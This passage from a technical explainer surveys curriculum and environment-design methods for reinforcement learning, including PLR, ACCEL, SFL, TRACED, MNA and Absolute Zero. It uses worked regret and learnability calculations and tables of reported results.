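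| Step | Reward | Prediction | Error δ | Return minus prediction | Positive value loss counts | MaxMC counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 + 0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 + 0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3 | -0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0 - 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Average | | | | | 0.167 | 0.233 |

With the settings from the team's maze experiments, γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.95, the positive value loss would be 0.163 instead of 0.167.

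If the learner then fails the same level with the same predictions, the return is below the prediction at every step, so the positive value loss drops to 0. MaxMC stays at 0.233 because the best return is still 0.9, while the L1 value loss rises from 0.2 to 0.67. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues describe positive value loss as highly biased because its target depends on what the current policy achieves. MaxMC reduces this bias by using the highest return recorded on the level. It can't do so on a first visit, when the only recorded return is the one the learner has just received.

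On an impossible level, every reward is 0 and so is R_max. If the value function is too optimistic and predicts 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the positive value loss is 0 and MaxMC is -0.2, so neither score gives the level priority. If it is too pessimistic and predicts -0.1 at every step, which a network can do even when no negative return is possible, both scores are 0.1. A sealed maze can therefore get into the buffer early in training. Once the value function predicts 0 there, both scores are 0, so the level falls in the ranking and the program eventually replaces it.

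Suppose each example task takes a single step and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the value function correctly predicts the pass rate p. A success exceeds the prediction by 1-p and happens with probability p, while a failure counts as 0. The average positive value loss is therefore p(1-p), which equals the learnability score. MaxMC is 1-p on any task the learner has solved at least once.

| Task | True regret | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
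|---|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: solved 1 time in 10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| D: solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| E: always solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rate A and B equally because the learner has never solved either, so the scores don't measure the regret in the minimax theorem. Rutherford and colleagues later found that, even for tasks the learner does solve, common regret estimates track success rate more closely than they track true regret.

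### Training only on replayed levels

In the original PLR, the learner trains on every new random level as well as on the replayed ones. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues show that this weakens the minimax regret argument. They treat training as a game with two generators, one that picks the levels with the highest regret and one that picks at random. The learner maximises its average return over the mixture, so it may have high regret on a few levels if that improves its return on the random ones.

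Let q be the share of training that uses replayed levels. At equilibrium, the learner's worst-case regret is at most 2(B⁺ - B⁻)(1 - q) above the minimum possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns run from 0 to 1 and q is 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1. At q = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and at q = 1 it is 0.

The team constructed an example in which the extra regret really occurs. With a top return of 100 and q = 0.5, it can have the following returns:

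| Policy | Special level 1 | Special level 2 | Each ordinary level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Compromise 1 | 52 | 0 | 26 |
| Compromise 2 | 0 | 52 | 26 |

The replay half of training uses the two special levels equally often. Random draws almost never produce a special level because there are so many ordinary ones. A specialist averages 50 on the replayed levels and 0 on the random ones, or 25 overall, while a compromise averages 26 on both kinds of level. The learner therefore ends up choosing between the two compromises at random, so it averages 26 on each special level, with a regret of 74.

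If the learner trains only on replayed levels, a specialist averages 50 and a compromise 26. The learner now chooses between the two specialists at random, and its worst-case regret is 50, the lowest any policy can achieve. But it earns nothing on ordinary levels, where a compromise would earn 26. Removing the random updates restores the minimax regret guarantee, but this is better only for a designer who cares more about the worst case than the average.

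In Robust PLR, the learner still plays new random levels so that the program can score them, but it doesn't train on those attempts. It trains on a level only after the level has entered the buffer and been selected for replay. If half of all episodes are replays, the learner makes half as many updates as it would by training on every episode, for the same amount of simulation.

Like PAIRED's theorem, the proof assumes that the game is at equilibrium. It also assumes a curator that can find the highest-regret levels, but in practice the buffer contains only randomly drawn levels, ranked by estimated regret. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues warn that the learner can't be expected to cope with a real setting that the level parameters can't describe.

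They compared the methods on eight kinds of unfamiliar maze and on 20 car-racing tracks copied from Formula One circuits, with ten training runs per method. They also tested REPAIRED, which adds replay to PAIRED and stops both agents from training on newly generated levels.

| Method | Mean return, mazes | Mean return, racing tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
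| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Both versions of PLR used MaxMC in the mazes and positive value loss in car racing, so the gap between them comes from the updates on random levels. On the racing tracks, robust PLR did better than PLR despite making half as many updates. In the mazes, its mean rose to 0.7 when it was given twice as much simulation to equalize the number of updates. REPAIRED did much better than PAIRED, but it did no better than random levels in the mazes and worse on the tracks. Replay clearly helped in these tests, and adding a trained generator brought no further improvement.

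Replay's lead over random levels depended on the random generator's wall budget. The maze results above come from levels with a budget of 25 walls. With a budget of 50, random levels were varied enough that learners trained on them, like those trained with replay, solved almost all the test mazes after about 500 million steps. PAIRED did worse than random levels in that setting. The team also reports that the random baseline in the original PAIRED paper had only 25 walls, which may partly explain that baseline's very low scores.

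### Editing stored levels: ACCEL

PLR can replay good levels, but it doesn't use them to create new ones. It draws each new candidate at random, and as the learner improves, fewer draws are hard enough to teach it anything. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL (Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels), which creates new levels by editing ones that already score well.

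After the learner trains on a stored level, the program makes a few random changes to a copy, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The learner plays the edited level without training on it, and the program scores the level by its positive value loss. If the score is high enough, the edited level enters the buffer, where the program can later select it and edit it again. In the maze experiments, the process started from empty rooms. Levels with more walls kept scoring well, so walls accumulated over many rounds of editing, and the final mazes had more walls and longer solutions than those from the other methods.

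The method assumes that a level a few edits away from a high-regret level usually has high regret too. In a maze, this is often false even for a single edit, because one extra tile can seal off the goal. Scoring each edited copy before training on it filters out most of these failures, since a sealed maze should score near 0. The assumption only has to hold often enough for the search to work better than drawing levels at random.

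Small edits can also change what the learner has to do. Parker-Holder and colleagues show three descendants of one maze that look similar from the start but have routes in different directions. A learner that memorised the original route would fail on some of them, so the learner has to explore.

On the usual hand-designed test mazes, ACCEL's typical solve rate was close to 100%, compared with just under 80% for robust PLR. The same learners then attempted mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training, with a limit of more than 5,000 steps. ACCEL's learners solved 53% and robust PLR's solved 25%, while the other methods failed. The successful learners roughly followed the left-hand wall, a rule that solves any maze whose walls are all connected. The larger mazes therefore tested whether a learner could apply one good rule for thousands of steps more than whether it had learned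 many different skills.

The second test used a simulated two-legged walker. Eight parameters described the stumps, pits, stairs and rough patches in its terrain. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that a learner on random terrain may resort to standing still, since it loses 100 points for falling. Across five test terrains, ACCEL reached close to 75% of the best possible performance, almost three times as much as robust PLR, the next best method. Each learner received the same number of updates, so total simulation varied between methods, from 1 to 2 billion steps.

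A longer run with five terrain parameters gave the following solve rates. ALP-GMM, the other comparison method, favours terrain where the learner's results are changing quickly.

| Test terrain | Robust PLR | ALP-GMM | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs, absent from training | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Mixed obstacles | 21% | 20% | 65% |
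| Extremely challenging mixture | 1% | 2% | 12% |

ACCEL's advantage came from both editing levels and starting with simple ones. When the team added editing to robust PLR but still started from random levels, performance improved in the mazes and on the walker. Starting simple helped more on the walker, where random levels were often too hard. A simple start isn't always possible, though. In hide-and-seek, for example, a level that is easy for the players may need a complicated layout. Parker-Holder and colleagues also expect larger design spaces to need some reward for variety, because regret alone doesn't prevent the buffer from filling with similar levels.

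The ACCEL paper compares its walker results with those of POET, an evolutionary method from 2019 that produces very difficult terrain. POET makes levels harder for the learner and keeps them useful with a hand-set rule that accepts only levels with a return between 50 and 300. This is a frontier band measured in points instead of pass rates, and its limits apply only to this walker. ACCEL uses estimated regret instead of the band, and it reached terrain of similar difficulty with a small fraction of POET's simulation, reported as under 0.05% in one part of the paper and under 0.5% in another.

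The learners are harder to compare, because POET trains a separate specialist for each terrain while ACCEL trains one learner for all of them. ACCEL's success rates were low on six terrains reconstructed from POET's results, though nine of its ten training runs solved at least one of them at least once in 100 attempts.

### When most random tasks are impossible: ATLAS

In these experiments, every level had the same instruction, such as reaching the goal or walking forwards. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026) applied robust PLR and ACCEL to cases where the instruction varies too. Its method, ATLAS, treats an instruction and a level as a pair, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square" with a particular arrangement of rooms, doors and objects. The learner receives a reward of 1 for completing the whole instruction and 0 otherwise.

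Most pairs of levels and instructions are impossible if the program draws the two separately. An instruction to open a red door can't succeed in a level without one, and each extra step adds another chance of a mismatch. With instructions of one to five steps and levels of one to six rooms, only 2.7% of random pairs were solvable, or about 110 in a batch of 4,096. In the fullest six-room levels, 31% of one-step instructions were solvable, but only 0.6% of five-step instructions were.

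Furelos-Blanco and colleagues scored the pairs with MaxMC. The buffer started with simple pairs and gradually filled with longer instructions and more crowded levels, and the share of solvable pairs rose to nearly 100%. This improvement came from the regret estimate, because the program didn't check whether a pair was solvable before storing it. The team checked solvability separately to measure the result.

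The learner trained on random pairs solved almost none of the problems in a large random test set, and both replay methods did far better. The team also tested an easier version, in which the program chose the instruction based on the objects in the level. This made 83.4% of random pairs solvable. Random sampling then solved about 91.6% of 150 hand-designed problems, matching robust PLR and ACCEL. Those two methods gained only 1 to 3% from the change, which implies that they were already solving around 90% of the hand-designed problems when nearly all random pairs were unsolvable.

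ACCEL learned faster than robust PLR early in training, but their final performance on the hand-designed problems was similar. ACCEL could edit the instruction, the level or both, and disabling either kind of edit significantly reduced performance. It also needed larger changes than its smoothness assumption would suggest. Compared with the standard 7 to 10 edits at a time, making only one reduced performance by about 40% and making three reduced it by about 15%, while making 20 had little effect.

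The easier version of the experiment suggests that most of the benefit came from avoiding impossible pairs rather than from finding the right difficulty among the possible ones. If a simple rule can make most random tasks solvable, it may help as much as a regret score. The team got a similar result with instructions that could be completed in several ways. Robust PLR clearly beat random sampling when most pairs were impossible, but did slightly worse when 84.8% were solvable.

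## Checking the regret estimates, and sampling by success rate instead

The scores above for positive value loss and MaxMC assume that the value function predicts the pass rate correctly. Rutherford and colleagues checked how they behave with a value function learned in training.

### Scoring 2,500 levels

The team built a simulator called JaxNav, in which a wheeled robot drives to a goal on a walled map 11 metres across. The robot receives only the distances to obstacles within 6 metres, its own speed and the direction of the goal. The team ran the best learner they had trained with PLR and MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten success-rate bins between 0 and 100%. The learner then played each level again in ten parallel copies of the simulator, for 512 steps each, and the team averaged the scores.

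| Score | Correlation with success rate | Correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMC | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Positive value loss | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| L1 value loss | 0.07 | 0.07 |

If the predictions were exact, MaxMC should fall as the success rate rises, except on levels that the learner never solves. Positive value loss should peak in the middle bins, so its linear correlation with success rate should be near 0. Instead, both scores tended to rise with the success rate, so they favored levels that the learner could already solve. The L1 value loss has a correlation of only 0.07 with success rate, which is hard to interpret because a score that peaked in the middle bins would also have a linear correlation near 0.

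Rutherford and colleagues don't give a correlation coefficient between the scores and learnability. From their plots, they report no correlation for MaxMC and a weak one for positive value loss, which varied so much that mastered levels ranked alongside half-solved ones. They also don't correlate the scores with true regret. But on solvable levels, regret falls as success rises, so a score that correlates positively with success tends to rise as regret falls. All of these figures come from one learner in one simulator.

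The team hypothesizes that the cause is poor value prediction. A robot that sees only its surroundings has trouble telling an easy map from a hard one. If the value function can't distinguish tasks C, D and E, it will learn to predict their average return, about 0.53, for all three.

| Task | Pass rate | Positive value loss, exact prediction | Positive value loss, shared prediction | MaxMC, exact prediction | MaxMC, shared prediction |
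|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

Every success now beats the prediction by 0.47, so positive value loss is 0.47p and the mastered task E gets the highest score. MaxMC gives all three tasks the same score. A task with no successes would score below zero on MaxMC, so over a whole set of levels MaxMC would also rise with the success rate.

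### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose leaving the value function out and scoring each level by its learnability, p(1-p). They justify the formula in three ways.

One rough argument for scoring levels by p(1-p), where p is the learner's success rate on a level, is based on expected improvement. The learner succeeds on an attempt with probability p, and its success rate can rise by at most 1-p. If one success were enough to master the level, the expected improvement from an attempt would be p(1-p). Real updates are much smaller, so the product is better used to rank levels than to predict improvement.

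The second comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, whose 2023 method ProCuRL picks tasks from a fixed pool. In two simple learning settings, they derived that the task with the highest p(1-p) is also the one with the greatest expected improvement at the next training step. The result is greedy, since it ignores what a task might contribute later.

The third is statistical. p(1-p) is the variance of an outcome that is either 1 or 0, so it measures how inconsistent the learner is. Its square root is the standard deviation, which sets the size of a GRPO update in Bay and Yearick's analysis.

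| Task | Learnability | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | 0 | 0 |
| B: solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 |
| C: solved 1 time in 10 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| D: solved half the time | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| E: always solved | 0 | 0 |

The two objectives differ on task B, which has the highest possible regret but no learnability. A generator that follows learnability won't select B until training on other tasks has made the learner good enough to solve it occasionally. If B needs a skill that no other task teaches, the learner may never reach that point. The advantage of using learnability is that it doesn't require knowing whether B is solvable.

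### Sampling For Learnability

The method built on this score, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), needs no trained generator and no antagonist. With its default settings, it repeats these steps:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the learner on each one for 2,000 steps without training it, and record its success rate.
3. Rank the levels by p(1-p) and keep the top 1,000.
4. Make 50 training updates, each on 256 levels. Half of these come from the 1,000 stored levels, all equally likely, and half are new random levels.
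5. Discard the stored levels and start again.

In a maze with a limit of 250 steps, 2,000 steps may allow as few as eight attempts, so the success rate p is itself a noisy estimate. The published runs depart from the defaults. The JaxNav runs trained only on the top 100 levels. The runs in ordinary mazes drew 25,000 levels at a time and made 100 updates between selections.

Rutherford and colleagues also measured what each method had stored during training in JaxNav, averaged over three runs. The highest possible learnability is 0.25.

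| Levels | Mean success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|
| All random levels drawn by SFL | 69% | 0.01 |
| PLR's buffer, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR's buffer, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL's buffer, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL's buffer, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| Levels selected by SFL | 59% | 0.22 |

The randomly drawn levels have a median success rate of 99%, so the agent either almost always or almost never solves most of them. PLR and ACCEL filtered out many of the levels it almost never solves, but the levels they kept were hardly more learnable than random ones. Taking only the 50 highest-scoring levels made no difference.

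SFL uses many extra simulation steps to select levels. In JaxNav with one robot, each selection takes 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use about 6.6 million. In the mazes, selection takes 50 million steps for every 6.6 million of training. This added little time because the simulator ran up to 25,000 levels in parallel on a graphics processor and the learner's weights didn't change during selection. A maze run took about 28 and a half minutes, slightly less than PLR's. The extra time was more noticeable with four robots, where SFL took 25 hours and ACCEL took 18.

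### Testing on each learner's worst levels

Most earlier papers tested their learners on a handful of hand-designed mazes. Rutherford and colleagues object that such mazes are arbitrary and don't test the main claim of regret-based methods, which is good performance in the worst solvable case. They instead take 10,000 random levels that a program has confirmed to be solvable, and have the learner play each one ten times. They then select the 1% of levels, or another percentage, on which that learner did worst, run it on those levels again, and report its success rate from the second run.

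The second run removes a bias. Without it, a learner that solved every level half the time would fail ten times in a row on about ten of the 10,000 levels by luck, and would wrongly appear unable to solve the worst 0.1%.

By this measure, SFL did better than every practical competitor in all four domains: JaxNav with one robot, JaxNav with four robots, the ordinary mazes, and XLand-Minigrid. Each XLand-Minigrid task combines a goal with rules for how objects interact, drawn from a database of 3 million. SFL was compared only with PLR and random sampling there, because ACCEL can't edit tasks that come from a fixed database.

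The team also counted how many of the 10,000 levels each method solved at each success rate, averaging over five or ten training runs. Adding up their counts gives the number of levels that each method solved at least about 90% of the time:

| Method | JaxNav, one robot | JaxNav, four robots | Mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 9,386 | 7,096 | 9,643 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 9,625 | 6,843 | 9,820 |
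| ACCEL with MaxMC | 9,459 | 4,943 | 9,836 |
| SFL | 9,797 | 8,284 | 9,864 |

With four robots, SFL has a large lead, and PLR and ACCEL do worse than training on random levels. SFL used more computing time than the other methods in that test, though all had the same number of updates. In the mazes, SFL's lead over ACCEL is 28 levels in 10,000, and most methods did about equally well on hand-designed mazes. A designer who cares about average performance in simple mazes gains little from SFL.

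Both these test levels and the levels SFL selects from are randomly generated, so the test is a weak measure of performance in situations that random generation rarely produces, such as a long labyrinth. Hand-designed mazes are arbitrary, but they can include such situations.

The team used 60 runs to tune SFL in JaxNav, compared with 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL, so extra tuning doesn't explain SFL's results. They also swapped the scores between methods. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC, and SFL with learnability beat every other combination, including SFL with positive value loss.

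Excluding levels that the agent always or never solves matters more than the exact shape of the score. In JaxNav, giving all levels with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1 the same score did worse than p(1-p) but still beat every regret-based method. Moving the peak of the score from p = 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better, while moving it to 0.99 worked badly.

### Regret with a solvability check

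These results could mean that regret is a bad target, or that the usual estimates of it are bad. Rutherford and colleagues ran a control in one-robot JaxNav to find out which. It follows the same procedure as SFL but scores levels by 1-p and samples only solvable ones. They call it Perfect Regret because 1-p is the true regret on solvable levels.

Perfect Regret matched SFL on both the worst levels and a hand-designed test set. Its learners had success rates below about 10% on 37 of the 10,000 test levels, compared with 28 for SFL, 85 for ACCEL, 91 for PLR and 179 for training on random levels. When the draw included unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly, because without the solvability check it is the minimax adversary's score.

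The control supports regret as a target and indicates that the problem lies mostly in the estimates. But it is a single test in one simulator, and Perfect Regret had information that the other methods lacked. It also can't show what happens when tasks like B are common. By the end of training, very few solvable levels in JaxNav were still beyond the learner, so ranking by 1-p would mostly have selected tasks like C, which learnability also selects. In a domain where most solvable tasks remain beyond the learner, the two scores would select very different tasks.

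If a short program can check whether a level is solvable, as in a maze, a designer can discard the impossible levels and rank the rest by 1-p. Without such a program, a designer can give a score of 0 to every level the learner has never solved and rank the others roughly by 1-p. Rutherford and colleagues tried such a score, which did about as well as p(1-p) in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that rose with the success rate, up to but not including 1, came closest to SFL's performance in XLand-Minigrid but did much worse in JaxNav. Of the scoring functions they tried, p(1-p) was the most reliable across domains.

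### Where sampling by success rate breaks down

SFL needs outcomes that are either success or failure, because otherwise p isn't defined. For graded returns, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns from repeated attempts at the same level, but they didn't test this.

The experiments also used only deterministic simulators. If a level ends with a coin toss that the learner can't influence, its pass rate stays at 0.5 and its learnability at 0.25, however well the learner plays. The T-maze that causes irreducible regret has the same effect, since a learner that guesses the branch is right half the time.

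The method also relies on fast simulation, because each selection takes ten million extra steps, which is practical on a graphics processor but not on a physical robot. Random generation must produce some levels of intermediate difficulty too, and the team warns that it may not when the space of possible levels is very large.

### Repairing the estimate: TRACED

Since the control suggested that the fault lay in the estimates, another response is to improve them. Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, keep most of ACCEL's procedure and change how it ranks stored levels. They train an extra network to predict what the learner will observe next, given its current observation and action. The network's average error over an episode goes into the score:

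estimated regret = positive value loss + α × prediction error.

The argument for the extra term splits regret into two parts, one from misjudging how valuable a situation is and one from misjudging what an action will lead to. The second part applies to a learner that plans with a model of the world. The learner in these experiments doesn't plan, and the prediction network only supplies the score, so the extra term is only loosely related to regret.

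The extra term is useful in one respect: it doesn't depend on reward, so Task B can score above 0 before the learner has ever solved it, if its layout is unfamiliar. But a sealed maze with an unfamiliar layout can also score above 0, and nothing in the formula separates the two.

TRACED also adds co-learnability, which is meant to capture how much training on one level helps with others. It is the average drop in estimated regret across the levels in the next training batch. If that batch has three levels whose scores go from 0.30 to 0.25, from 0.20 to 0.10, and from 0.10 to 0.10, the average drop is 0.05. Every level in the preceding batch gets this 0.05, so it takes many batches to find out which level caused the drop. TRACED then ranks levels by estimated regret plus β times co-learnability.

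The following are mean solve rates on 12 test mazes, over ten training runs:

| Method | After 10,000 updates | After 20,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 23% | 41% |
| Regret-guided diffusion | 28% | 55% |
| Robust PLR | 45% | 65% |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% |
| TRACED | 66% | not reported |

TRACED clearly learned faster, reaching 66% in about 14 hours, while robust PLR took about 32 hours to reach 65%. Without TRACED results at 20,000 updates, we can't tell whether it also ends up higher. On the two-legged walker, where the maximum return is 300, TRACED averaged 90 after 10,000 updates, while ACCEL averaged 50 after 10,000 and 63 after 20,000. The walker figures come from only five runs, and the results varied a lot from run to run.

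It is less clear which of the two additions helped, because two tests with five runs per version gave conflicting results. In the first, run in the mazes, Cho and colleagues removed each addition in turn. The solve rate was 65% with only the prediction error and 40% with only co-learnability, compared with 70% with both and 49% for ACCEL. In the second, they set each addition's weight to zero, which should be equivalent to removing it, but the solve rate was 50% with only the prediction error and 60% with only co-learnability.

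Cho and colleagues cite the work on SFL but don't compare their method with SFL in the mazes or on the walker. Their method's advantage over ACCEL therefore doesn't show whether a better regret estimate works better than simply measuring the success rate.

### Repairing the estimate: Maximised Negative Advantage

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* does make that comparison. Its four authors, three of whom also worked on the SFL paper, argue that positive value loss measures the wrong prediction errors, since it is high when the learner does better than predicted, while a hard level should make the learner do worse. MaxMC needs at least one attempt with a high return, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

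The proposed replacement, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), identifies positions from which the learner earned less than its value function predicted. Suppose that halfway through a maze, the value function predicts a return of 0.9, but the learner then gets lost and earns nothing. If the prediction is right and the maze is deterministic, a better policy could reach the same position and then earn 0.9, so the best possible return is at least 0.9.

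At each step, the simplest version subtracts the learner's actual outcome from the best outcome visible from that point on. In the earlier three-step example, ignoring discounting, it gives the following scores for a failed attempt with a return of 0 and a successful one with a return of 0.8.

| Step | Prediction | Best in sight, failure | MNA counts | Best in sight, success | MNA counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
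| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.8 | | 0.07 |

Positive value loss ranks the two attempts in the opposite order, scoring the failure 0 and the success 0.167. The full version of MNA also includes shorter look-aheads, which limits the effect of a single overoptimistic prediction.

Overoptimism is still a danger, because a sealed maze can look promising until the last wall. MNA therefore sets the score to 0 for any level the learner has never solved. This protects against task A but ignores task B, as learnability does. MNA's claimed advantage over SFL is that it gets more information from each attempt, so it needs far fewer attempts per level.

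The paper also introduces DEGen, a trained generator that builds the maze as the learner explores it, filling in new squares when they come into the learner's view. Unlike PAIRED's generator, DEGen gets a share of the MNA score at every step, which makes it easier to work out which choices earned the reward.

The team compared the methods on hand-designed levels in three settings, with eight runs per method. The first was the ordinary maze. The second added a key and a locked door to the maze, and every test level required the key. The third was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

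| Method | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR, positive value loss | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR, MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR, MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL, MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen, MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In both kinds of maze, SFL again beat PLR with either of the older estimates, but all three methods using MNA beat SFL. The gap was widest in the mazes with a key, where most random levels don't need the key because the learner can walk around the locked door. The paper suggests that learnability does worse because it uses only the final outcome of an attempt. A level that the learner fails half the time because the route is long scores the same as one it fails half the time because it forgets the key, and the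 first kind is much more common.

DEGen's advantage grew with the size of the maze. After training on 21-by-21 levels with a key, DEGen solved 80% of the test levels, compared with 43% for PLR and 31% for ACCEL, both using MNA. The comparison didn't include SFL at this size. A DEGen run in the ordinary mazes took almost 26 hours, compared with about 11 for SFL and 7 for PLR. When DEGen's generator was trained on positive value loss or MaxMC, it did no better than random levels, and usually worse.

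This doesn't overturn the earlier results for SFL, whose main advantage in mazes was on each learner's worst levels. The newer paper instead reports average solve rates on a few hand-designed levels. It also used the same SFL settings with and without the key. In both cases, it filled half of every training batch with random levels, although Rutherford and colleagues had found that training only on selected levels worked better in the harder JaxNav simulator.

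The ranking changed again in Sokoban, where ACCEL did far better with MaxMC than with MNA, and SFL solved almost nothing. A single unreachable box makes a Sokoban level impossible, so most random levels are unsolvable and many of the rest are very hard. The authors suspect that MaxMC works better when hard levels make up a large share of those that score above 0. They don't explain SFL's result, but a possible reason is that SFL discards its stored levels after every round and has to find new ones by sampling at random. PLR can keep the rare solvable level, and ACCEL can build on it by adding one box at a time.

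## Choosing a reward formula for a language model that writes questions

PLR, ACCEL and SFL can all draw on randomly generated levels. Questions for a language model can't be generated the same way, because random words almost never form a question. The generator is usually another language model, trained with reinforcement learning to write questions that earn a high reward. SFL used its scores only to rank levels and pick the top ones. Training a generator also depends on how far apart the scores are, so the exact formula can matter more.

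### Four formulas on the same tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, reward the generator with 1-p for any question that the learner solves on some attempts and fails on others. A question with a pass rate of 0 or 1 earns nothing. A common alternative is the tent, which takes its name from the shape of its graph:

1 - 2|p - 0.5|.

The tent reward rises in a straight line from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at p = 1. R-Zero, which trains on majority-vote labels, combines this reward with a penalty for repeated questions.

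Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, list both formulas next to the one from SPICE, a system whose generator writes questions about documents. If each attempt counts as 1 or 0, SPICE's reward for a valid question is

exp(-(p(1-p) - 0.25)²/0.02).

The table also includes learnability, multiplied by 4 so that it peaks at 1.

| Task | Pass rate p | Absolute Zero | Tent | 4p(1-p) | SPICE |
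|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| B: solvable, never solved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| C: solved 1 time in 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| D: solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E: always solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's formula differs from the minimax score only at p = 0, since 1-p is already 0 at p = 1. It rewards the generator most for the hardest question that the learner gets right at least once. This reward also equals regret on every task in the table except B. The other three formulas reward the generator most for questions that the learner solves half the time.

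Above p = 0.5, the tent simplifies to 2(1-p), exactly twice Absolute Zero's reward, so the two formulas rank questions differently only when the learner usually fails some of them. Suppose training raises the learner's pass rate on C from 0.1 to 0.5. Absolute Zero's reward for C falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the generator gets more reward by moving on to harder questions as soon as the learner starts to improve. The tent's reward for C rises from 0.2 to 1, so the generator gets more reward by writing similar questions until the learner solves half of them.

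The tent and learnability always rank questions in the same order, so a method that keeps only the highest-ranked questions would select the same set with either. The choice matters when the formula is used as a reward to train the generator. Moving from p = 0.4 to p = 0.5 raises the tent by 0.2 but raises learnability, 4p(1-p), by only 0.04, so learnability gives the generator little extra reward for reaching exactly p = 0.5.

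The formulas also differ in how they reward questions the learner can only guess at. If the learner guesses among ten equally likely answers, its pass rate is 0.1, and Absolute Zero's formula gives the generator a reward of 0.9. With two equally likely answers, the reward falls to 0.5 under that formula but reaches its maximum under the tent formula.

### Absolute Zero: one model in two roles

Absolute Zero uses one language model as both the generator and the learner, with a different prompt for each role. Training starts from a pretrained model and uses no questions or answers written by people. Every task is built from a program, an input and the program's output for that input, and the model has to work out one of the three from the other two.

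One of the programs in the paper replaces each 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 in a list with 2, 3, 1, 0 or 4 respectively, then adds up the results. For the input [1, 2, 3], it calculates 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. It could be used in three kinds of task:

| Task type | What the learner sees | What it must produce | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input [1, 2, 3] | The output | It must equal 4 |
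| Abduction | The program and the output 4 | An input | The program must return 4 for it, so [4] is also correct |
| Induction | Half of a set of input-output pairs and a short description | A program | It must also be right on the hidden pairs |

Each training step works as follows.

1. For deduction and abduction, the generator sees six earlier tasks and writes a new program and input. For induction, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description.
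2. Python runs the program and records the output. It rejects programs that crash, use banned modules or give different outputs on two runs.
3. The learner makes eight attempts at each valid task, which gives the pass rate for the generator's reward.
4. The learner answers a batch of tasks, and Python checks the answers.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model on its results in both roles.

The learner gets 1 for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and -1 for a badly formatted one. The generator gets the Absolute Zero reward for a valid task. A proposal that fails Python's checks counts as badly formatted and earns -1, so the generator gets a lower reward for a broken program than for a task that the learner never solves.

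Every deduction and abduction task has at least one correct answer because Python has already run the program. Alice's demonstrations gave a similar guarantee in the self-play scheme of Sukhbaatar and colleagues. A deduction or abduction task with a pass rate of 0 is therefore solvable but too hard for now, and giving it no reward mainly steers the generator away from tasks of that kind.

A correct answer may still be practically impossible to find. For example, if a program applies a cryptographic hash to its input, an input that gives the right output exists, but nobody could work it out. The banned modules include two that would make such programs easy to write. Induction has a weaker guarantee, because several programs can fit the visible pairs and disagree on the hidden ones. The description is supposed to identify the intended program, but nothing checks whether it does.

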